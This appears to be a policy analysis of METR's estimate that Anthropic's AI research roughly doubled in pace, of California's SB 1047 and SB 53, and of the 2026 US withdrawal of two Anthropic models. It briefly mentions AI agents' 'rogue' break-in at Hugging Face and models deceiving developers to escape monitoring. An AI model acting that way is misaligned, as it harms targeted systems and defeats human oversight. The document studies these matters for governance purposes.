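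## The November 2026 measurement of faster research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The seven-and-a-half-month window in the last calculation also starts when the pace of software progress has doubled, but that calculation assumed that AI does all the research, and people still do much of it at Anthropic. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the strongest partial evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, though the public can see less than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

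### What METR did

METR wanted to know whether progress inside Anthropic had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

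The team worked from records and conversations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. The team did get benchmark scores for those models and the date each became available to most employees. An outsider who follows product launches has neither, and learns of a model only after people inside the company have already been using it.

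Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same steady trend before and after it. Including the unreleased internal models makes that interpretation hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in a recent Anthropic publication, to about 1.9.

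### How the benchmark index works

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. Models soon outgrow any single benchmark, so the index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. If models A and B took an old test, and B and C took a newer one, B's two results show how much harder the newer test is. The index can then compare A with C, although they never took the same test.

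Estimating capability from test scores requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that assumption can determine whether progress appears to slow down or speed up. Suppose successive models raise the score on a test from 50 to 90 percent in one year and from 90 to 99 percent in the next. If task difficulty follows a bell curve, the second year brought 18 percent less progress than the first. If it follows a logistic curve, which looks similar but has slightly fatter tails, the second year brought 9 percent more.

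This is a large source of uncertainty in METR's result.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it |

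The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumption about task difficulty moves the estimate from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise reflects abilities the models already had. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which might make its own trend the better guide.

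A change in training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that progress sped up after 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others. Reasoning models can't fully explain the rise at Anthropic, since they were common well before October 2025. But the company had a relatively slow stretch before then, which could make the later rise look bigger than it is.

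METR's overall judgement of "about twice" compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed with it, and they based it partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. It applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work, such as deciding which experiment to run next, may have been slower.

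### Separating AI from computing power and staff

A company can speed up its progress without AI by training larger models, hiring more people or running more experiments. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training. This is METR's firmest finding about causes, and Anthropic's records are the right place to check it.

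The other causes are harder to separate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. This percentage is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

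If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as it used to.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is less than half. His objection concerns the computing power for experiments, as distinct from the computing power for training finished models. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

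labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and Anthropic also doubles the computing power for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so AI's direct contribution is a little under half of the increase. To double the speed of progress through labour alone, AI would have to multiply labour by 3.5.

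If the company bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, AI is arguably still the underlying cause of the acceleration. But a government has to know what it can control, and on Tadepalli's account, a limit on computing power for research would remove much of the acceleration even if nobody restricted the use of AI. The incentive he describes doesn't by itself establish how much Anthropic's research computing power grew, but the company's records could.

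### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Anthropic's published figures about itself are more dramatic than METR's. It reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of its code in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount of code merged per engineer had been constant for the company's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work by themselves for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

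Even a real gain in coding produces a smaller gain in progress toward better models. The table shows this reduction in four steps. The assumptions are made up, except for the first figure and the formula that Tadepalli uses.

| What increases | Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged | Anthropic's figure | 8 times |
| Useful code | Half of the code adds nothing | 4 times |
| Research labour | Coding used to take 40 percent of research time, and the rest is no faster | 1.43 times |
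| Pace of software progress | Labour^0.55, with no extra computing power for experiments | 1.22 times |
| Pace of improvement in models | Software used to supply half the progress, and computing power for training grows as before | 1.11 times |

An eightfold increase in code thus speeds up model improvement by 11 percent. Other assumptions would give different results, but only extreme ones would have faster coding alone double the pace. If METR is right that the pace doubled and that AI caused it, AI must be helping with much more of the research than writing code.

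Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes similar steps in the opposite direction, from faster progress to the labour it requires. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. For models to improve twice as fast while computing power for training grows as before, software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising, and she arrives at roughly 10 times today.

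In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff gave a similar figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence, because Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

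The share of research that AI leads may be a better indicator than the amount of code. By Anthropic's estimate, AI now does 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision from people, up from 1 percent. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup has to come from tasks that people and AI do together, or from research that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

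### The redacted evidence

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted information, and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

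*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, along with METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current speed-up. Outsiders can therefore check some of the argument that progress is faster, but very little of the argument about why it is faster or whether this will continue.

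Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions would make the assessment harder for outsiders to verify, and gave commercial sensitivity as a second reason for them. Both reasons are believable. If the details would help rivals go faster, publishing them would also leave governments with less time. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it other reasons to control what people read about it, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains each deletion.

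In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it left out how close the company was to the doubling that its own policy treats as a threshold.

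METR's conclusion still deserves some weight because METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it published results that weaken its headline finding, such as the 1.1 and the 1.4. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming its expectations. However, only one team saw the evidence, Anthropic decided what that team could see, and METR will presumably want access again. METR said that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

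Suppose an official thinks the speed-up is as likely to be real as not, and that METR would report a speed-up 80 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. The report should then raise her estimate that it is real from 50 to 80 percent. The redacted evidence might raise that estimate to 95 percent or lower it back to 50, but she can't know which, and the agreement of a hundred other readers of the same report adds no evidence. Full access might not resolve the question either, because METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

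Opaque judgement is a poor basis for rules. In its May review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR could identify weaknesses in evidence that readers could see, such as the answer options in the staff survey. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Companies don't make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify or falsify, and the science of losing control of AI is still too young to have settled methods. The argument applies to the report that Cotra's own employer published six weeks later.

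A second team of evaluators, or officials with the right clearance, could partly solve some of these problems by reading the unredacted version and saying whether they agree, without publishing it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. That access would at least allow a comparison between the two companies.

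### Harder tests and shorter forecasts

Anyone can test public models, so evidence from them doesn't have this problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present METR's evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. They conclude that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

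Timing skilled people on test tasks becomes very expensive as the tasks get longer. If a test has 50 tasks that each take a working month (160 hours), and three people attempt each one, the timing takes 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's work. Evaluators can hire many people at once, but they also have to invent the tasks and check the answers. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, it grows from 16 hours to 160 in just over 13 months.

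Outdated tests also make the capability index less reliable. When the best models score above 90 percent on most benchmarks, estimates of their progress depend more on the assumed spread of the hardest tasks. Measurements of acceleration could therefore become less certain as acceleration becomes more important.

Forecasters revised their timelines without waiting for better tests. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They now give AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting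 group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

These revisions show how seriously informed people took the news, but they add little new evidence. The AI Futures Project gives the estimate of faster research at one company as its main reason for revising its forecast, so treating METR's report and the new forecast as separate evidence would count the same evidence twice. Mowshowitz changed his own expectations only slightly because he had already assumed something like this.

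Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, which depends on the returns to research effort.

Davidson thinks the assessment is more informative about the supply of labour than about computing power, since a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in research labour. Progress roughly doubled even though, as he understands it, labour had accelerated and computing power had not. This rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips, but a shortage of computing power could still appear later. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also expanded its computing power for experiments, the evidence against that view is weaker,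 because the extra labour had extra chips to work with.

### What would show that the loop is closed

METR did not find a closed loop. According to METR, as quoted by Chan and Huamani, AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that this could change soon.

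The most direct evidence would be records that list each essential step in making a model, from choosing the research direction to deciding that training is finished, and state whether a person did anything that changed the outcome. If people approve every step but never change anything, their approval may no longer be essential. Anthropic could test this by letting AI carry out an entire small training project without human intervention.

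Evidence about causes would also help. Anthropic knows when each internal model became available to its staff, so evaluators could check whether progress sped up after those dates. A stronger test would give the newest model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the others, with the same computing power for all teams. This would separate AI's effect from the effects of hiring and extra chips, and could replace the subjective 80 percent with a measurement. However, it would show only how much AI helps, and a company might be unwilling to delay access for half of its teams.

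Evidence of compounding will take longest to appear. If the pace has doubled once and now stays constant, Anthropic will make as much progress in the year from October 2026 as it would have made in two years at the old pace. If the pace keeps rising and doubles again over that year, Anthropic will make about 2.9 years' worth. After the first six months, the totals would be 1.0 and 1.2 years' worth, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

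## California's frontier AI laws and the delay between evidence and law

METR could report on the pace of Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence to make public. A legislature can require disclosure. California passed a disclosure law for developers of the most advanced AI models in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill and asked for better evidence. The law took effect 694 days after the vetoed bill was introduced.

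### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before training a model. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harms", and they couldn't have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have updated the definition of covered models.

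*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) gives cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction as examples of critical harms. No AI model had yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, so the vetoed bill could have made a company hold back a product because of something that had never happened. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill.

Both sides could cite the same evidence. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The Assembly committee's analysis treats such results as signs of serious risk. But neither result shows that anyone could have built a weapon, and people who thought the harm speculative could point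 to the many steps between identifying a molecule or pathogen and carrying out an attack.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because of what it regulated. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so a law about large models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

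His other reason was the evidence. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wrote that a state law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems first. These positions are hard to combine. If empirical evidence means recorded harm, California would have to wait for a catastrophe before passing a law to prevent them, and Newsom had rejected waiting. If it includes laboratory results and forecasts, California already had some, and the dispute was about how much is enough, which Newsom didn't specify in his message.

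### The expert report of June 2025

Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a working group on the question. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes no position on any particular bill. It argues that policymakers can use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence, as well as observed harm. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

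The report quotes the evidence dilemma from the first *International AI Safety Report* and responds that when evidence is scarce, early laws should produce more of it. For example, they could require developers to publish what they know and report harmful incidents, and protect outside researchers who test the developers' models.

Much of the argument is historical. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and researchers were warning about its security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted the student, but the weaknesses remained and became much harder to fix once the network was commercial.

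Tobacco companies told the public the science was uncertain even though their own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful. Strong evidence of a link to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the first American warning label, a single line, came in 1966. Oil companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative.

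Bommasani and colleagues also give seat belts as an example of how safety rules can succeed without ruining an industry. Requiring them saved many lives and didn't make cars unaffordable. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968. The report adds that society has only a fraction of that time to settle its rules for AI.

The danger was real in all these cases, so they are good evidence of the harm done when a warning is missed, but they can't show how often people raise false alarms. The tobacco and oil companies also knew about a danger and hid it, so disclosure would have helped. With automated AI research, the company itself may not know there is anything to disclose, as when Anthropic noticed an acceleration in its own progress only after it had happened.

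The evidence about weapons had grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Most of this evidence came from reports that companies chose to publish, which is an argument for requiring them. On a 2024 index of openness, the major developers averaged 31 percent for what they disclosed about reducing risks.

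### What SB 53 requires

Wiener had introduced another bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Three weeks after the expert report came out, he expanded it into a transparency bill. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the expanded bill as an application of the report's "trust, but verify" approach. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

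| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers that have over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| If a model looks dangerous | No release if the risk is unreasonable | The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required |
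| Who can update the definitions | A state board | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains which capability thresholds they use and what they do when a model reaches them. Developers choose the thresholds, but the state's Attorney General can sue a developer that doesn't follow its framework. This gives some legal force to what used to be voluntary promises. A developer can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

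With each new model, the developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects some whistleblowers.

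Newsom's objection to regulating by size applies to SB 53 almost as well as to SB 1047, since both use the same computing threshold. SB 53 also has a threshold based on company size, which business groups pointed out the expert report had warned against. The biggest change was in the burden on companies, c in the earlier model, which fell a long way. Better evidence may have helped persuade the governor, but a less burdensome measure also needs less evidence to justify it. We can't tell from the outcome how much each change mattered.

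The bill became lighter still in its last months. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made the risk assessments for internal use confidential. Anthropic supported the amended bill and said it put "trust but verify" into practice, although the audits had been the main means of verification. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement now depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

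### Disclosure first, restrictions later

SB 53 is the first step in a strategy where a government makes companies reveal what they know, then uses that information to decide whether to restrict them. Disclosure prevents little harm directly and is useful mainly because it may get proof of a danger to the government sooner, which would lower h, the chance that the proof comes too late.

In the earlier example, with a 36 percent chance that the danger is real, waiting for proof costs 25.9 if h is 50 percent and 18.0 if h is 10 percent. A disclosure law that cut h from 50 to 10 percent would save about 8 for a government that insists on proof, more than the 5 that the full emergency measure costs. But acting at once costs 19.3, so the same law would save only about 1 for a government willing to act on partial evidence. Passing a disclosure law first is therefore most useful where legislators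 won't act without proof, as in California.

The strategy works only if companies have to disclose evidence about the danger in question, someone with the power to act sees that evidence, and restrictions can follow quickly. SB 53 doesn't specify what evidence would justify a restriction. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

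### What the law has brought to light

The public can read the frameworks and model reports, although several companies published similar documents before the law required them to. Incident reports and the summaries about internal use are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly account of incidents, with names removed, but only from January 2027. Outsiders have therefore had no official count of reported incidents during SB 53's first year.

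SB 53 did not cover the best-known incident of 2026, the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Wiener called this omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions suggest why. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

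The legislature narrowed an earlier, broader definition in response to opponents. This saves companies from reporting trivial faults, but it also excludes near misses, which give warning with the least harm. Because the law is meant to produce evidence before a catastrophe, it should depend less on people getting hurt.

California began to change course after these events. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory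 standards and oversight. California was moving on to restrictions, as the strategy intended, but largely because of incidents that SB 53 hadn't required anyone to report.

### AI research inside the companies

SB 53 applies to models that a company uses only internally, which many earlier rules ignored. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compare SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They examined the texts in January 2026, so their findings cover what the rules require, not how well companies comply.

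| Rules | What they require for internal use | What officials may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Risk summaries every three months, and incident reports within 15 days | Which companies the law covers, since there is no register, and the data behind the summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and registration of developers | Which internal systems each company has, and the data behind the summaries |
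| EU code of practice | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed test results, which companies have to report only for models they put on the market |

In both states, a developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines the word. A company could go from a few experiments to relying on a model for most of its research with no clear point at which extensive use began. Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily through February. By March its abilities may be very different, although no single change seemed important. The state eventually receives a summary but has no independent way to check it.

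The EU's rules have a different weakness. When a model never goes on sale, European officials mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. The AI Act probably still applies if the company builds the model into its own internal tools, and the exemption for scientific research shouldn't cover work on commercial models.

SB 53 is even less suited to detecting automated AI research, because companies don't have to report how much of their research AI does or how quickly their models are improving. A doubling of the pace of research is not in itself a catastrophic risk under the law, because such a risk must involve a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Chan, Winter and colleagues made a similar criticism of reporting rules in general in a September 2026 paper.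 METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled came from a voluntary arrangement.

Even a revealing summary might not reach legislators. SB 53 expressly allows the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature incident reports and whistleblower reports. That provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, and the law limits access to them to staff with a specific need to know.

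Employees could fill some of these gaps, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The new protections cover employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents and exclude contractors. An engineer who notices that AI now runs most experiments may not qualify, although an older state law still protects employees who report legal violations.

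### 694 days in doublings

The length of task that AI can complete is a rough measure of how far AI advanced while California considered its frontier AI laws. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated this length for 14 models using a larger set of tasks. An online analysis of the update, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, estimates that the length has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, or doubled every 110 days. The table applies this rate to the dates of the expert report and the bills. The bill dates come from LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

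| Period | Days | Doublings of task length |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 introduced to veto | 235 | 2.1 |
| Veto to expert report | 261 | 2.4 |
| Expert report to signing of SB 53 | 104 | 0.9 |
| Signing to entry into force | 94 | 0.9 |
| Total | 694 | 6.3 |

After 6.3 doublings, AI that could once manage a ten-minute task can manage one that takes about 13 hours. At METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, there would be 3.3 doublings, or about a tenfold increase. The danger may not have grown as much as either figure. SB 53 should also stay useful longer than a law tied to one benchmark, because it requires companies to keep their frameworks up to date.

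The delay also had benefits, as companies published new evidence and the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none. But if the danger is an intelligence explosion, a similar delay could take up all the time available to act, which was about seven and a half months in the central calculation based on the September paper. Even SB 53, which only required disclosure, took 359 days from introduction to entry into force.

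### Where the time goes

Institutions have to notice a danger, agree on a response, enact it and enforce it. Different powers could shorten each step, but most of these powers reduce the influence of elected legislators or the public.

SB 53 somewhat shortens the time officials take to notice a danger. At the faster rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by almost 80 percent between two quarterly summaries. Officials would notice sooner if they could inspect companies' records at any time, or if they had the live access to data that Kwon and Casper say nuclear inspectors have. The public would then have to trust officials who act on secret information. Business groups also warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal even the summaries.

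California spent most of the delay reaching agreement, with 496 of the 694 days going to a bill that failed and a report on what to do instead. Legislators can have this argument in advance by passing a law with an automatic trigger. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes controls that switch on when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear, with reviews every three or six months. He designed the scheme for public bodies and hasn't tested it, but a regulator could use the same idea.

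Triggers rely on measurements that may be ambiguous. If California had set a trigger at a doubling of the pace of AI research, METR's November 2026 report might or might not have met it, because the estimate depended so heavily on the method. Companies also produce much of the data and could learn to stay just below the threshold. And when a trigger takes effect, no legislator has to defend the decision in that case. It would be safer to let an ambiguous measurement trigger something modest, such as an immediate audit, and to make any stronger measure expire unless the legislature confirms it.

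SB 53 took 265 days to go from introduction to signature. An agency with standing power to write rules could be much faster. SB 1047 would have given its board some of this power, and an earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. In the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions once a year, and changing them takes another bill. This keeps the decision with elected legislators, but an outdated threshold could remain for a year or more after officials notice the problem. Letting an agency update the technical definitions, but not add new duties, would reduce accountability less than a general power to write rules. The legislature could also require the agency to publish its reasons.

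Newsom's order of September 2026 was another way to shorten the delay. His office announced its next steps about two months later, whereas SB 53 took nearly nine months to become law. A governor can tell state agencies what to do, but generally needs a basis in legislation to impose new duties on companies. Ziosi and twelve colleagues, three of whom had worked on the expert report, argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

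SB 53 is weak on enforcement, the last step. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, and $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The law gives nobody a new power to halt a dangerous project. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop one, which is slower than an emergency order from an official but puts the evidence before a judge. Officials who can issue emergency orders themselves can act within days, as the federal government did in June 2026, but one office may then stop a company based on confidential and mistaken evidence. Putting a short time limit on these orders and requiring a prompt court hearing would reduce that danger without losing much speed.

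In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September, Wiener and four other sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws wrote that AI progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". They called on the leading AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development.

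Bores and colleagues didn't offer the agreement as a replacement for legislation. If the companies agreed, they could start before any legislature finished a bill. But each company could refuse or leave, and voters would have no say in the terms. Bores and colleagues therefore want independent third parties to be able to verify the agreement, a safeguard that California's legislature removed from SB 53 a year earlier.

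## The US order to withdraw two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used a single letter to get two Anthropic models withdrawn worldwide, three days after their release. By comparison, California took 694 days to turn concerns about frontier AI into a law that only required disclosure. The department acted on partial evidence, most of which it did not share, and lifted the order 18 days later. Officials have since influenced the release of other models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, and its rules are still secret.

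### From the executive order to the withdrawal

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

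Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order on models of this kind, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for AI companies. A company could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and electronic spying agency, would decide. The company could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it. The order stated that this part did not authorise mandatory licensing.

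| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | −10 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | −3 |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter, and Anthropic withdraws both models | 0 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 | 14 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and access returns the next day | 18 |
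| 8 July | Axios reports that OpenAI may launch GPT-5.6 broadly | 26 |

The voluntary framework didn't exist yet on 12 June, so Commerce used export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by sending it a letter, without the public consultation that new rules normally require. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

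The letter barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users within hours.

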